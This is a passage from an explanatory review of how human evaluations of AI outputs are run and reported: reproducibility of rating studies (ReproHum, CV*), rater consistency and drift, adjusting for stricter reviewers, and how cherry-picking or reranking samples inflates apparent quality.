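The choice of anchor still matters. Another experiment included two strong programs, Stablecodec and ESC. Stablecodec scored lower than ESC in the one-system test with a poor anchor, and again when the researchers repeated the comparison. With a better anchor, it scored higher than ESC. Stablecodec scored higher in the ordinary MUSHRA test with either anchor. The researchers suspect that the poor anchor's particular distortions influenced the raters, but they couldn't explain the whole pattern. Two laboratories would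 need to use the same anchor to compare their results.

A pairwise comparison uses no rating scale and includes no third system that could change the answer. Cooper and Yamagishi call this the extreme case of zooming in. When the systems are close in quality, direct comparisons also seem to repeat better than separate scores. Camp and colleagues reran Google's listening tests and found that direct comparisons correlated at 0.975 with the originals, while differences between two separately collected mean scores correlated at 0.835. The correlation for separately collected scores was 0.945 when systems were paired at random, since those pairs usually differed more in quality. Separate tests are good enough to tell a poor voice from a good one, but less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

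Pairwise tests don't solve the problem of unsuitable raters. The screening test that most MTurk workers failed was a set of pairwise comparisons. A second study that recruited such workers might find no difference between a human and a machine, whatever format it used. The format also doesn't always affect the outcome. In *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024) compared separate grades, pairwise choices and a format in which listeners pick the best and worst of several clips, and judged all three broadly equally valid. They used clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, where many of the voices were easier to tell apart than today's.

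### Repeating a study as closely as possible

If most disagreements between studies come from changes in the raters, the question and the competing systems, then a faithful copy of a study should give the same result. This largely held at Google, where Camp and colleagues repeated studies within about a year of the originals and the average score changed by only 0.015 points. But Google already had all the materials, while most people who want to check a result work elsewhere and start from a published paper.

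Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that an evaluation should support the same conclusions when repeated, and that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) virtually never check whether it does. Belz leads ReproHum, a project set up to run such checks. The Spanish research centre CiTIUS, in its description *ReproHum*, says the plan is for more than 50 coordinated repeats with 20 partner laboratories. Two laboratories repeat each chosen experiment and aren't allowed to discuss it with each other. To keep the cost down, they repeat one question on one dataset instead of a whole paper.

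The project measures how far apart the results are with a statistic called CV*. This is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for having only two or three studies:

$$CV^* = 100 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right) \times \frac{s^*}{\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of studies, $\bar{x}$ their average score and $s^*$ their standard deviation, adjusted for small samples. The analyst first shifts the scale so that its lowest point is zero. With two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average. Suppose a system scores 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. The shifted scores, 3.71 and 2.85, differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so CV* is 26.

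In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) treat values up to about 10 as good, up to about 30 as medium, and higher values as poor. The laboratories publish their repeats in the ReproNLP series, whose organisers expect the fifth edition, in 2025, to be the last. Three cases from that edition show how differently a repeat can turn out.

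| System | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Informativeness of summaries (−1 to 1)* | | | |
| Human-written summary | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| MCLAS | 0.06 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| NCLS | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.0 |
| NCLS+MS | −0.18 | −0.19 | 1.7 |
| *Readability of questions and answers (1 to 5)* | | | |
| Human-written | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.5 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.1 |
| PAQ baseline | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.9 |
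| *Meaning kept in rewritten sentences (0 to 100)* | | | |
| Paraphrase | 90.29 | 45.81 | 65.2 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.76 | 73.32 | 16.7 |
| Augmented zero-shot | 86.47 | 65.10 | 28.1 |
| Dual RL | 85.29 | 68.24 | 22.1 |
| Human-written | 85.29 | 74.81 | 13.1 |
| Zero-shot | 69.71 | 49.44 | 33.9 |

The summaries come from Bai and colleagues' 2021 study of systems that summarise a text in another language. In both the original study and the repeat, seven raters marked the best and worst of four summaries. The average CV* was 1.08, the lowest for any human evaluation in ReproNLP up to then, and the four systems ranked in the same order both times.

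The second group of five raters was much stricter about the questions and answers that systems had written about children's stories. Every score fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points, but the order didn't change. The two studies would therefore have led to the same conclusion about which system wrote more readable questions, but might have led to different conclusions about whether the questions were good enough for children.

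The third case is a 2022 study by Reif and colleagues, which tested systems that rewrite a sentence in another style. In both the original study and the repeat, six raters scored how much of the meaning survived. The system that came first in the original came last in the repeat, and its score fell from 90 to 46. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, fewer than chance would give on average. The top five systems in the original scored within five points of one another, so another group of raters could easily have reordered them, but that doesn't explain such a large drop. When the organisers had language models rate the same outputs, the results didn't clearly support either study.

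The average CV* was 25.85 for the questions and answers and 29.86 for the rewritten sentences. Both count as medium, although one repeat confirmed the whole ranking and the other largely overturned it. CV* also depends on where the scores fall on the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, a change from 5.0 to 4.5 gives a CV* of 13, while a change from 2.0 to 1.5 gives 67. Belz and colleagues therefore also report correlations and the share of pairs that keep their order.

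Some of the worst matches between original and repeat results came from very small panels. In a 2022 study by August and colleagues, two raters checked scientific definitions for factual errors. Counting only errors they both agreed on, they found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. When two new raters repeated the check, they found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems almost disappeared.

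An apparent reversal can also mean very little. Three groups of four raters compared two summarisers, MemSum and NeuSum. MemSum won in the original study and the first repeat but lost in the second, where the average ranks were 1.49 and 1.46, almost a tie. The fairest reading is that a panel of four was too small, though the results look contradictory if we only count which studies agree on the winner.

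Across the 26 evaluations that ReproNLP covered from 2023 to 2025, those with more raters generally had a closer match between the original and repeat results. All but one of the evaluations known to have used seven or more raters had a CV* below 23. Evaluations that asked raters to compare outputs had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for those that asked them to grade outputs separately. The two evaluations with the worst match asked raters to count things, such as redundancies in a text. Part of that may come from the statistic, because counts are often close to zero, where small differences produce a high CV*. For example, if one study finds an average of one redundancy and another finds two, CV* is 67.

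These patterns are suggestive at best, because the evaluations differed in many ways at once. Those with many raters often asked simple questions too. A 2021 comparison of paraphrasing systems gave almost the same results in two laboratories, each with 120 raters, but the raters only had to choose which of two sentences was closer in meaning to the original.

### Why most studies can't be repeated

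The studies that ReproHum repeated were unusual because it was possible to repeat them at all. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the project searched a leading NLP conference and journal for suitable studies from 2018 to 2022 and found 177 papers. The team dropped 61 of them, for example because the paper only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat.

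Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers had enough public information for someone to repeat the study. The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116, sent reminders, and heard back from 39%. Many who answered couldn't help, often because the study had been run by a graduate student who had left without keeping the files. Some companies wouldn't release theirs. The team ended up with complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

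Belz and colleagues chose six experiments and found flaws in five. The errors included published figures that made systems look better or worse than the ratings did, and a faulty setup for shuffling the outputs. One team gave attention checks to only some raters and excluded those who failed from further work, but kept their earlier ratings. Another relied on a preferred rater instead of averaging. Belz and colleagues found these problems only because the researchers had shared their files, so experiments by researchers who never answered may well have similar flaws.

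The team stopped trying to copy studies exactly. Where a detail remains unclear, the laboratories now agree on a sensible version and both use it. A good evaluation should give the same result despite such small differences, but they make a failed repeat harder to interpret. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, tried to repeat a test of how fluently language models continue a text. They had limited information about the original and no access to its pool of participants or their individual answers. They couldn't reproduce the results, and without those answers it is hard to tell whether the people or the procedure caused the difference.

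Image and video researchers have the same problem. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 37 recent papers on generating images from text. Many used only automatic measures, and others described their human evaluation too poorly for anyone to repeat it. The researchers published a standard procedure with ready-made questions, a rating interface and a template for reporting results. *SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a stricter procedure for a related task, criticises theirs for giving too little guidance on screening participants and for leaving out attention checks.

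Reporting remains incomplete despite the template. According to *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), researchers who evaluate generated video still mostly recruit raters themselves, and many don't report how many they used, how they trained them or how they checked the raters' work.

### What a report has to contain

Two surveys show which details papers most often leave out. Chiang and colleagues checked 80 papers from a 2022 speech conference. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 about systems that write longer texts.

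| Detail | Speech papers that omit it | Text papers that omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the team recruited raters | 78% | 65% |
| Instructions to raters | 64% | about half |
| Number of raters | about a third | 23% |
| Number of outputs rated | 28% | 15% |
| How the team screened raters or handled invalid answers | 85% | – |
| Whether raters were native speakers | 61% | – |
| Raters' location | 89% | – |
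| Raters' pay | – | 71% |

Mei and colleagues checked the papers for 20 details, and more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Reporting is probably worse than that suggests, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague. Still, reporting may have improved a little. About half of the older papers that Belz and colleagues examined left the number of raters unclear, compared with 23% of the papers Mei and colleagues checked, although the two samples aren't directly comparable.

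Among papers that gave numbers, the typical study used three raters and 170 outputs. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to choose the sample size. With one independent vote on each of 170 pairs of outputs, a test would reliably detect only a win rate of about 62% or more. Many of these studies were therefore unlikely to give the same result again, even with perfect reporting, unless the systems differed greatly in quality.

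Another team needs the following to check a result:

- the outputs themselves, how the researchers chose them, and every other system, anchor and reference in the test
- the exact question, the labels and steps of the scale, the instructions, and a screenshot of what raters saw
- the number of raters, where they live, what languages they speak, and how the researchers found, screened, trained and paid them
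- how many ratings each output received and each rater gave, and how the researchers ordered the outputs
- whose ratings they discarded and why, how they combined the rest, and how they calculated the margin of error
- the scores as numbers, and each rater's individual answers under a code instead of a name

Researchers can easily overlook the need to publish raters' individual answers. Reif and colleagues published their scores only as a bar chart, so the team that repeated the study had to measure the bars by counting pixels. Individual answers also let readers recalculate the averages, which is how some of the errors in the ReproHum studies were found, and check whether a few raters decided the outcome.

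Most of this fits in a paragraph and an appendix. Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph describing their own survey, which also shows how easily details go wrong. It gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for their yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51.

Belz and colleagues recommend a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, but warn that researchers can fill it in and still be too vague. They know what they did, so they don't notice what they have left out. One suggested solution is for someone outside the team to complete the form from the paper alone and note where they get stuck.

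## Do the same raters give the same scores later?

Most of the repeated studies described so far recruited new raters. When the scores changed, the new raters may have had different standards, but the original raters might also have scored differently if asked again. To measure how much one person's scores vary, researchers have that person score the same item twice. Intra-rater agreement is how closely the two scores match.

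A team can check this by hiding repeats in a single session, for example by playing ten of a rater's 100 clips a second time without mentioning it. This is cheap, but a rater who recognises a clip may repeat the grade from memory and so appear more consistent than they are. The team can also call raters back weeks or months later. By then they will have forgotten most of their grades, but their standards may have changed too. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew.

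Analysts can measure a rater's consistency with statistics designed for two raters, such as kappa, by treating the first and second scores as if they came from different people. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation ratings, instead averages the differences between the two scores on a 100-point scale. If a rater gives a translation 80 and later gives it 70, the difference is 10.

### Why few studies report it

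Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported intra-rater agreement, less than 0.07%. Many of the other papers had no raters, so the share is higher among papers that could have reported it. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, where some researchers still run this check. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) asked roughly 30% of its annotators to redo their work two months later.

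Cost is one likely reason that other researchers don't repeat items. Ten repeats for every hundred clips make a study 10% more expensive without adding any new clips. Raters also drop out. In Abercrombie and colleagues' own experiment, 30 people began the first task and only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. Researchers also tend to assume that a person would give the same answer again.

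### How inconsistency limits agreement

Suppose two raters share exactly the same standard, but each also makes random errors. If each rater's scores correlate 0.6 with their own earlier scores, 60% of the variance comes from real differences between items and 40% from error. Only the 60% is common to both raters, so their scores can be expected to correlate just 0.6 with each other, even though they have no difference of opinion. In general,

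$$r_{AB} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two raters' scores, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the correlations between each rater's scores and their own earlier scores. The correlation between the two raters' standards is $\rho$, which is 1 if they share one standard.

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.45 between two raters. If each rater's scores correlate 0.6 with their own earlier scores, the correlation between their standards is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. If each were perfectly consistent, it would be 0.45, and their disagreement would come from different standards. A team needs to know how much of the disagreement is random error, because scoring everything twice and averaging reduces that error but can't reconcile different standards.

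The same error limits how well an automatic metric can appear to perform. A metric that matched the raters' shared standard perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with the scores of one such rater.

### How consistent are raters?

In two recent studies, people rated some of the same AI outputs twice. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts score 30 answers from ChatInvent, an AI agent that AstraZeneca uses in drug discovery. Five of the answers came up twice. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organisations graded AI images on how well the images portrayed their communities. One of them graded some images again six months later.

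The other studies concern ordinary text, not AI outputs. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items a second time without being told which were repeats. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return", then repeated the whole task twice.

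| What people judged | Raters | Time between | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI outputs* | | | |
| Answers from a drug-discovery agent | 5 | Same set of questions | 82% identical, weighted kappa 0.69 |
| Images of a disability community | 1 | 6 months | Weighted kappa 0.54 |
| *Ordinary text* | | | |
| Four labelling tasks | 16 | 2 weeks | 74% identical |
| Antithesis in research papers | 2 | Same labelling job | 76% and 84% identical |
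| Where an episode of a myth begins | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.47–0.73 |
| What the episode does in the story | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 |

The drug-discovery experts agreed with their own earlier scores (weighted kappa 0.69) only slightly better than with one another's (0.59). Kappa isn't a correlation, but if it behaves roughly like one, dividing 0.59 by 0.69 corrects for each expert's own inconsistency and gives 0.86, so their standards would be more alike than their scores suggest. Five repeated answers are too few to be sure, and agreement varied widely between questions. When the experts judged whether the agent had kept to its intended role, one marked 1 answer out of 30 as falling short and another marked 13, though each may have applied their own reading of the instructions quite consistently.

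The crowd workers disagreed with their own earlier labels 26% of the time and with other workers' labels 33% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore be inconsistency within each person. Self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so no worker was much more reliable than the rest. But Abercrombie and colleagues had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on typical material.

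They also suggest combining the two kinds of agreement to find out why raters disagree. If raters disagree with one another but each repeats their own answers, they probably have different opinions. If they also change their own answers, the item may be ambiguous or the raters careless. The idea makes sense, but their own test didn't support it. Two researchers labelled the texts subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the labels didn't match the pattern of agreement. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on the labels, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

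The expert who reread the myths had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the low figures. This person put the boundaries in similar places each time but often changed the labels. Translation raters who highlight errors and grade their severity also make two decisions, and they may be more consistent about one than the other. A team that measures only the consistency of the final score would miss that difference.

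### Why one person's scores change

Some changes in a rater's scores are random and go in both directions. Rater drift is a change over time in the rater's standard, so it moves scores mostly in one direction. Suppose a rater hears 40 clips twice and changes 12 of the grades. Six changes up and six down would suggest inconsistency, while ten down and two up would suggest that the rater has become stricter. Random changes would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

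Scores may drift because the rater gets tired, falls into habits, learns to see flaws, or changes their idea of what is good enough. The right response depends on the cause. A tired rater needs a break, and the scores from the end of the session may be worthless. A rater who has learned to notice flaws is giving better scores than before, so the early scores need redoing.

#### Fatigue and habit

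Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for signs of fatigue and habit in the labelling of ordinary text. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled about 3,500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement between the students, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. No student labelled the same tweet twice, so this is only indirect evidence about each student's consistency.

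The students also gave the same label more times in a row as the work went on. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the students had begun to label without paying close attention. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If the overall mix of labels were in random order, the average run would be about 1.6. In a randomly ordered batch with 60% neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive tweets, it would be 1.8 even if the students were as attentive as before.

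The students' agreement was much more closely related to when they worked than to how fast they worked. For tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, and for tweets they labelled more than a day apart it was 0.65. The later batches ran into deadlines and the end of term, and the students spread the work over more days. Their typical time per tweet also fell, from about 20 seconds to under 9, but this doesn't explain the drop in agreement, because most of the speed-up came early, while they still agreed well.

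The study doesn't establish whether fatigue, habit or less contact between the students caused the drop, because the later batches differed in several ways at once. Three people who label 901 tweets within a minute of one another are probably working side by side. They couldn't see one another's labels, but they may have talked. The drop is still large enough to worry anyone running a long project.

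#### Learning to see flaws

The clearest early report of raters learning is *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016). The researchers asked crowd workers to tell real pictures from generated ones. When workers received feedback on their mistakes, they got better at finding flaws, and the generator scored drastically worse.

Salimans and colleagues give no figure for this effect, but another of their results suggests how large it could be. Crowd workers correctly sorted 78.7% of a set of small pictures as real or generated, where half came from the team's best generator. The researchers themselves sorted more than 95% correctly. If a panel of workers improved that much, its error rate would fall from 21% to under 5%, and the generator would seem far worse even though it hadn't changed. The researchers were probably more motivated than the workers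 and more familiar with the pictures, so feedback alone might not close the whole gap.

Feedback doesn't help with every task. It barely helped people recognise machine writing in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. People may find it easier to learn from a distorted face than from a paragraph with no obvious flaws.

Raters can also learn without feedback. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* examines images whose grades had changed after six months. In several cases, the rater had lowered the grade after noticing something new, such as a blindfold or a cane that the person in the image was using wrongly. The paper concludes that the rater's judgment had become finer, but notes that the second round was shorter, which may have left more time for each image. The overall spread of grades was similar in both rounds, so the rater had not become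 much stricter in general. A few examples also can't show why the other grades changed.

#### Shifting standards

A rater may also notice the same flaws as before and mind them more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can also answer that both chatbots are bad. They kept only votes on chatbots whose versions were fixed, leaving 1.26 million from May 2023 to August 2024.

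For the same pair of unchanged chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Yet voters didn't change their minds about which chatbot was better, since the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

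A change in who voted can't account for the whole rise, because the share also grew by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. The site identifies voters by network address, though, so some of these "voters" may be several people in one office. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Fatigue from using the site can't explain that, but experience with better chatbots elsewhere could.

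Visitors write their own questions, so hardly anyone judged the same answer twice. Harder questions would also produce more "both are bad" votes, but the rise remained when the researchers accounted for language, subject and several measures of difficulty. They had no access to the questions, so they may have missed a change that those measures don't capture. They also can't tell whether visitors expected more or read more closely, and they count both as being pickier.

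The effect was large enough to hide more than a year of improvement in chatbots from anyone who tracked only the share of "both are bad" votes. Based on the votes, a typical chatbot from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But that share, across the whole site, was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### A stricter reviewer joins

A company that rates its own product month after month faces a further problem, because its panel of raters changes. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist of nine categories, including delays, interruptions and sound quality. The researchers averaged the nine results into an index and measured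 it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores typically vary between recordings.

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch. Within the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. When a reviewer that strict takes half the work, the raw average falls by about 0.40 standard deviations even if the agent hasn't changed.

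In the last complete batch, on 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, so the effect was 0.34. A simplified version of the case, with A's average on 9 May set to zero, shows what happened to the raw score:

| | 9 May | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's average | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reviewer B's average | – | −0.31 |
| Share of recordings scored by B | 0% | 43% |
| Raw average of the batch | 0 | 0.14 |

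The actual raw average rose by 0.13. Over the whole period from late March to 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.53, while the trend in the raw scores was almost exactly zero. A manager looking only at raw averages would have thought that five months of engineering had made no difference.

The adjustment is possible because the reviewers overlap. A and B judged the same agent in the same fortnight, so the gap between their averages within that batch measures the difference in their severity. A is equally severe in both batches, so a change in A's average measures a change in the agent. If B had replaced A instead of joining, the average would have fallen from 0 to −0.31, and nobody could have worked out from the scores that the agent had improved.

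This reasoning assumes that A and B got interviews of similar difficulty, because they scored different recordings. It also assumes that B was more severe than A by a constant amount, but the gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 across nine batches, more than chance would explain. This variation matters little for the overall trend, since A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.12 a month, compared with 0.10 for the adjusted scores.

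Each category needs its own adjustment. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation, and B reported fewer critical failures than A in the same batches. If 0.79 were added to all of B's category scores, they would still be too low for delays and would become too high for structure, so engineers who relied on them might fix the wrong thing.

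Comparing A with B cannot reveal a drift that they share. If both had become more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the gap between them would have stayed the same, and the scores would have risen about as fast as they did even if the agent had never improved. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that the reviewers' standards were stable.

Some evidence comes from outside the panel. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems, because they stayed roughly level while the technical requests grew. The number of interviews about doubled over the same period. By the summer, the firm was also finding its candidates in different ways, and the new candidates may have been more or less inclined to complain. The requests make it more likely that the agent really improved, but they can't show by how much.

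### Keeping scores comparable

The easiest way to keep changes in a rater's scoring from biasing a comparison is to randomize the order. If raters grade all of system A's clips in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon, tiredness may lower B's scores. If the clips are shuffled, tiredness affects both systems about equally. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator called 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The order was random, so comparisons between groups of passages are still fairly safe. But the rate nearly doubled between sessions, so it is hard to say how often such passages are annoying.

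That annotator's hidden repeats barely showed the change. Of 80 repeated passages, the annotator switched two to "annoying" and none the other way, which could easily be chance. Repeats are better for measuring overall consistency, but a team still needs a fair number of them. If a rater gives the same answer on 40 of 50 repeats, the margin of error on that 80% is about 11 percentage points.

Shuffling works only for outputs that exist at the same time. To compare this year's system with next year's, a team can save some of this year's outputs and mix them into next year's test. These reference items don't change, so if their scores do, the raters have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes the same method for checking automated judges against items with permanent human scores. Micro1 could have mixed some March recordings into the August batch. If A had scored them 0.3 standard deviations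 higher than in March, about 0.3 standard deviations of the apparent improvement would have come from A rather than the agent.

Reference items can reveal drift that all reviewers share, which overlap between reviewers cannot. Chen and colleagues tested this by using votes on other unchanged chatbots to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

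There have to be enough reference items that raters don't start to recognise them. The items also go out of date. Suppose listeners have become stricter about badly timed breaths, but the reference clips come from an old system that didn't produce breaths. They would score the old clips as before, and the team would wrongly conclude that the listeners' standards hadn't changed.

When a panel has to change, the safest approach is to replace raters gradually, so that each newcomer shares some batches with someone who was there before. If A overlaps with B, and B later overlaps with C, an analyst can compare A with C even if they never worked together. But each handover adds uncertainty. If the severity gap at each handover has a standard error of 0.05, the comparison across four handovers has a standard error of 0.10. Having two raters score some of the same items, not just items from the same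 batch, would also rule out the possibility that one of them got harder items.

Finally, a team can recalibrate its raters by having them score examples with agreed grades and discuss the differences. This can correct a rater whose scores have drifted, but the discussion is a form of feedback, and Salimans and colleagues' experience suggests that feedback can change scores drastically. A team that recalibrates halfway through a study may cause the kind of shift in scores it was trying to prevent. It is better to recalibrate between studies and have the raters score the same reference items just before and just after, so that the team can measure the change.

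## How does choosing which samples to show change the result?

Cherry-picking means showing or testing selected outputs as if they were typical. If a developer generates 100 clips and sends raters the best five, even flawless raters can score only those five, and their scores are poor evidence of the quality of the other 95.

Selecting samples is legitimate when the product does it too. If a translation system picks the best of many candidates for every customer, like some of the WMT systems mentioned earlier, a test without that step would underrate the translations customers receive. But a developer who picks the best of 20 translations by hand for a brochure is advertising quality that customers won't get.

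It matters whether the developer discloses the selection and whether users would benefit from the same selection. If an image service lets users press a button for another picture, an illustrator can look through ten and keep the best, but someone phoning an automated booking line gets only the first try. Many products fall somewhere between these two.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

If a share $p$ of a system's outputs is good, the chance that $n$ independent tries include at least one good output is

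$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one output in ten is good, 25 tries will include at least one good output 93% of the time. The table also shows how far the best output lies above the system's average if quality follows a normal distribution, and how often that best output would beat a single output from an equally good rival system.

| Tries | At least one good output, if 1 in 10 is good | Average lead of the best output, in standard deviations | Wins against an equal rival's single try |
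|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.85 | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.54 | 91% |
| 25 | 93% | 1.97 | 96% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2.51 | 99% |

Suppose a voice's clips have an average quality of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of ten clips will average about 4.3, and the best of 100 about 4.8.

The last column doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If A shows the best of ten outputs, B shows its only one, and the systems are equally good, each of the eleven outputs is equally likely to be the best, so A wins ten times in eleven, or about 91%. More generally, if A shows its best of $n$ and B its best of $m$, A wins $n/(n+m)$ of the comparisons. The raters make no mistakes here, and collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 91%.

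Selection can also make a worse system win more often than a better one. If system A's average is one standard deviation below system B's, A wins about 24% of comparisons when each shows one unselected output, but about 68% when A shows its best of ten and B still shows one.

Even when both systems get ten tries, showing only the best output from each can change the winner, because selection helps erratic systems more than steady ones. Suppose A's scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and B's average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. B is better on a typical try, but the best of ten averages 4.5 for A and 3.8 for B. A suits an illustrator willing to look through ten pictures, while B suits the booking line.

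These figures hold only if whoever picks the best output agrees perfectly with the raters. If the picker's scores correlate at 0.5 with the raters' judgments, the gain is about half as large.

### Tries, seeds and prompts

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 with a few sample texts. The most famous, labelled "machine-written, 10 tries", continues an invented news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In a footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI admitted that choosing the samples by hand involved "some meta-cherry-picking", but thought they were fairly representative. It also reported that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones.

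Few demonstrations disclose this much, but readers still can't tell how often GPT-2 would write a good unicorn story. If half its attempts were good, ten tries would typically include five good ones. Even if only one in ten was good, ten tries would include at least one good story 65% of the time. The label also leaves out any prompts that OpenAI tried and didn't show. A developer who tries 20 prompts ten times each and publishes the single best text has picked the best of 200, but could truthfully label it "10 tries". Even the chosen story mistakenly gives the unicorns four horns.

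A developer can make the same choice by picking random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same model, prompt and seed normally produce the same output. Publishing the seed lets others reproduce a picture, but the developer may have looked through 500 seeds to find it.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to choose prompts. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) recommends spending a limited rating budget on items where automatic metrics give the systems very different scores, since these are more likely to show which system is better. But the metrics' mistakes can then affect which items people rate. If a metric wrongly scores a set of translations as faultless, people may never see them or discover the mistake.

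Experiments with poetry show how selection affects readers. *Comparison of the Beauty of Human-Made and AI-Generated Haiku Poetry* (Hitsuwari, Yun and colleagues, 2022) found that AI haiku made with human intervention were rated more beautiful than either human haiku or AI haiku made without it. The unaided AI haiku only rivalled the human ones, according to Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022). A headline saying that AI writes more beautiful haiku than people would therefore depend on the human help.

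The effect can be small. In a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink, readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones when a person had picked the best AI poems, but they could when the researchers drew them at random. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes the differences between the two conditions as small. Both descriptions can be right, because a small difference may be enough to change whether a result is statistically significant.

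With newer models, readers may be unable to tell AI poems from human ones even when the AI samples aren't selected. For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a model in a poetry workshop and then used it to generate 30 poems. Fifty humanities students and graduates each read three of these poems, drawn at random, and three by established poets. They judged 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human poems to be human. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The human poems were themselves selected, since established poets don't publish everything they write.

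### Automatic reranking

A program can also choose which samples to show. The first version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, made 512 pictures for each caption, and a second model chose the one that matched the caption best. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) disclosed this in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* and wrote that they had picked nothing by hand.

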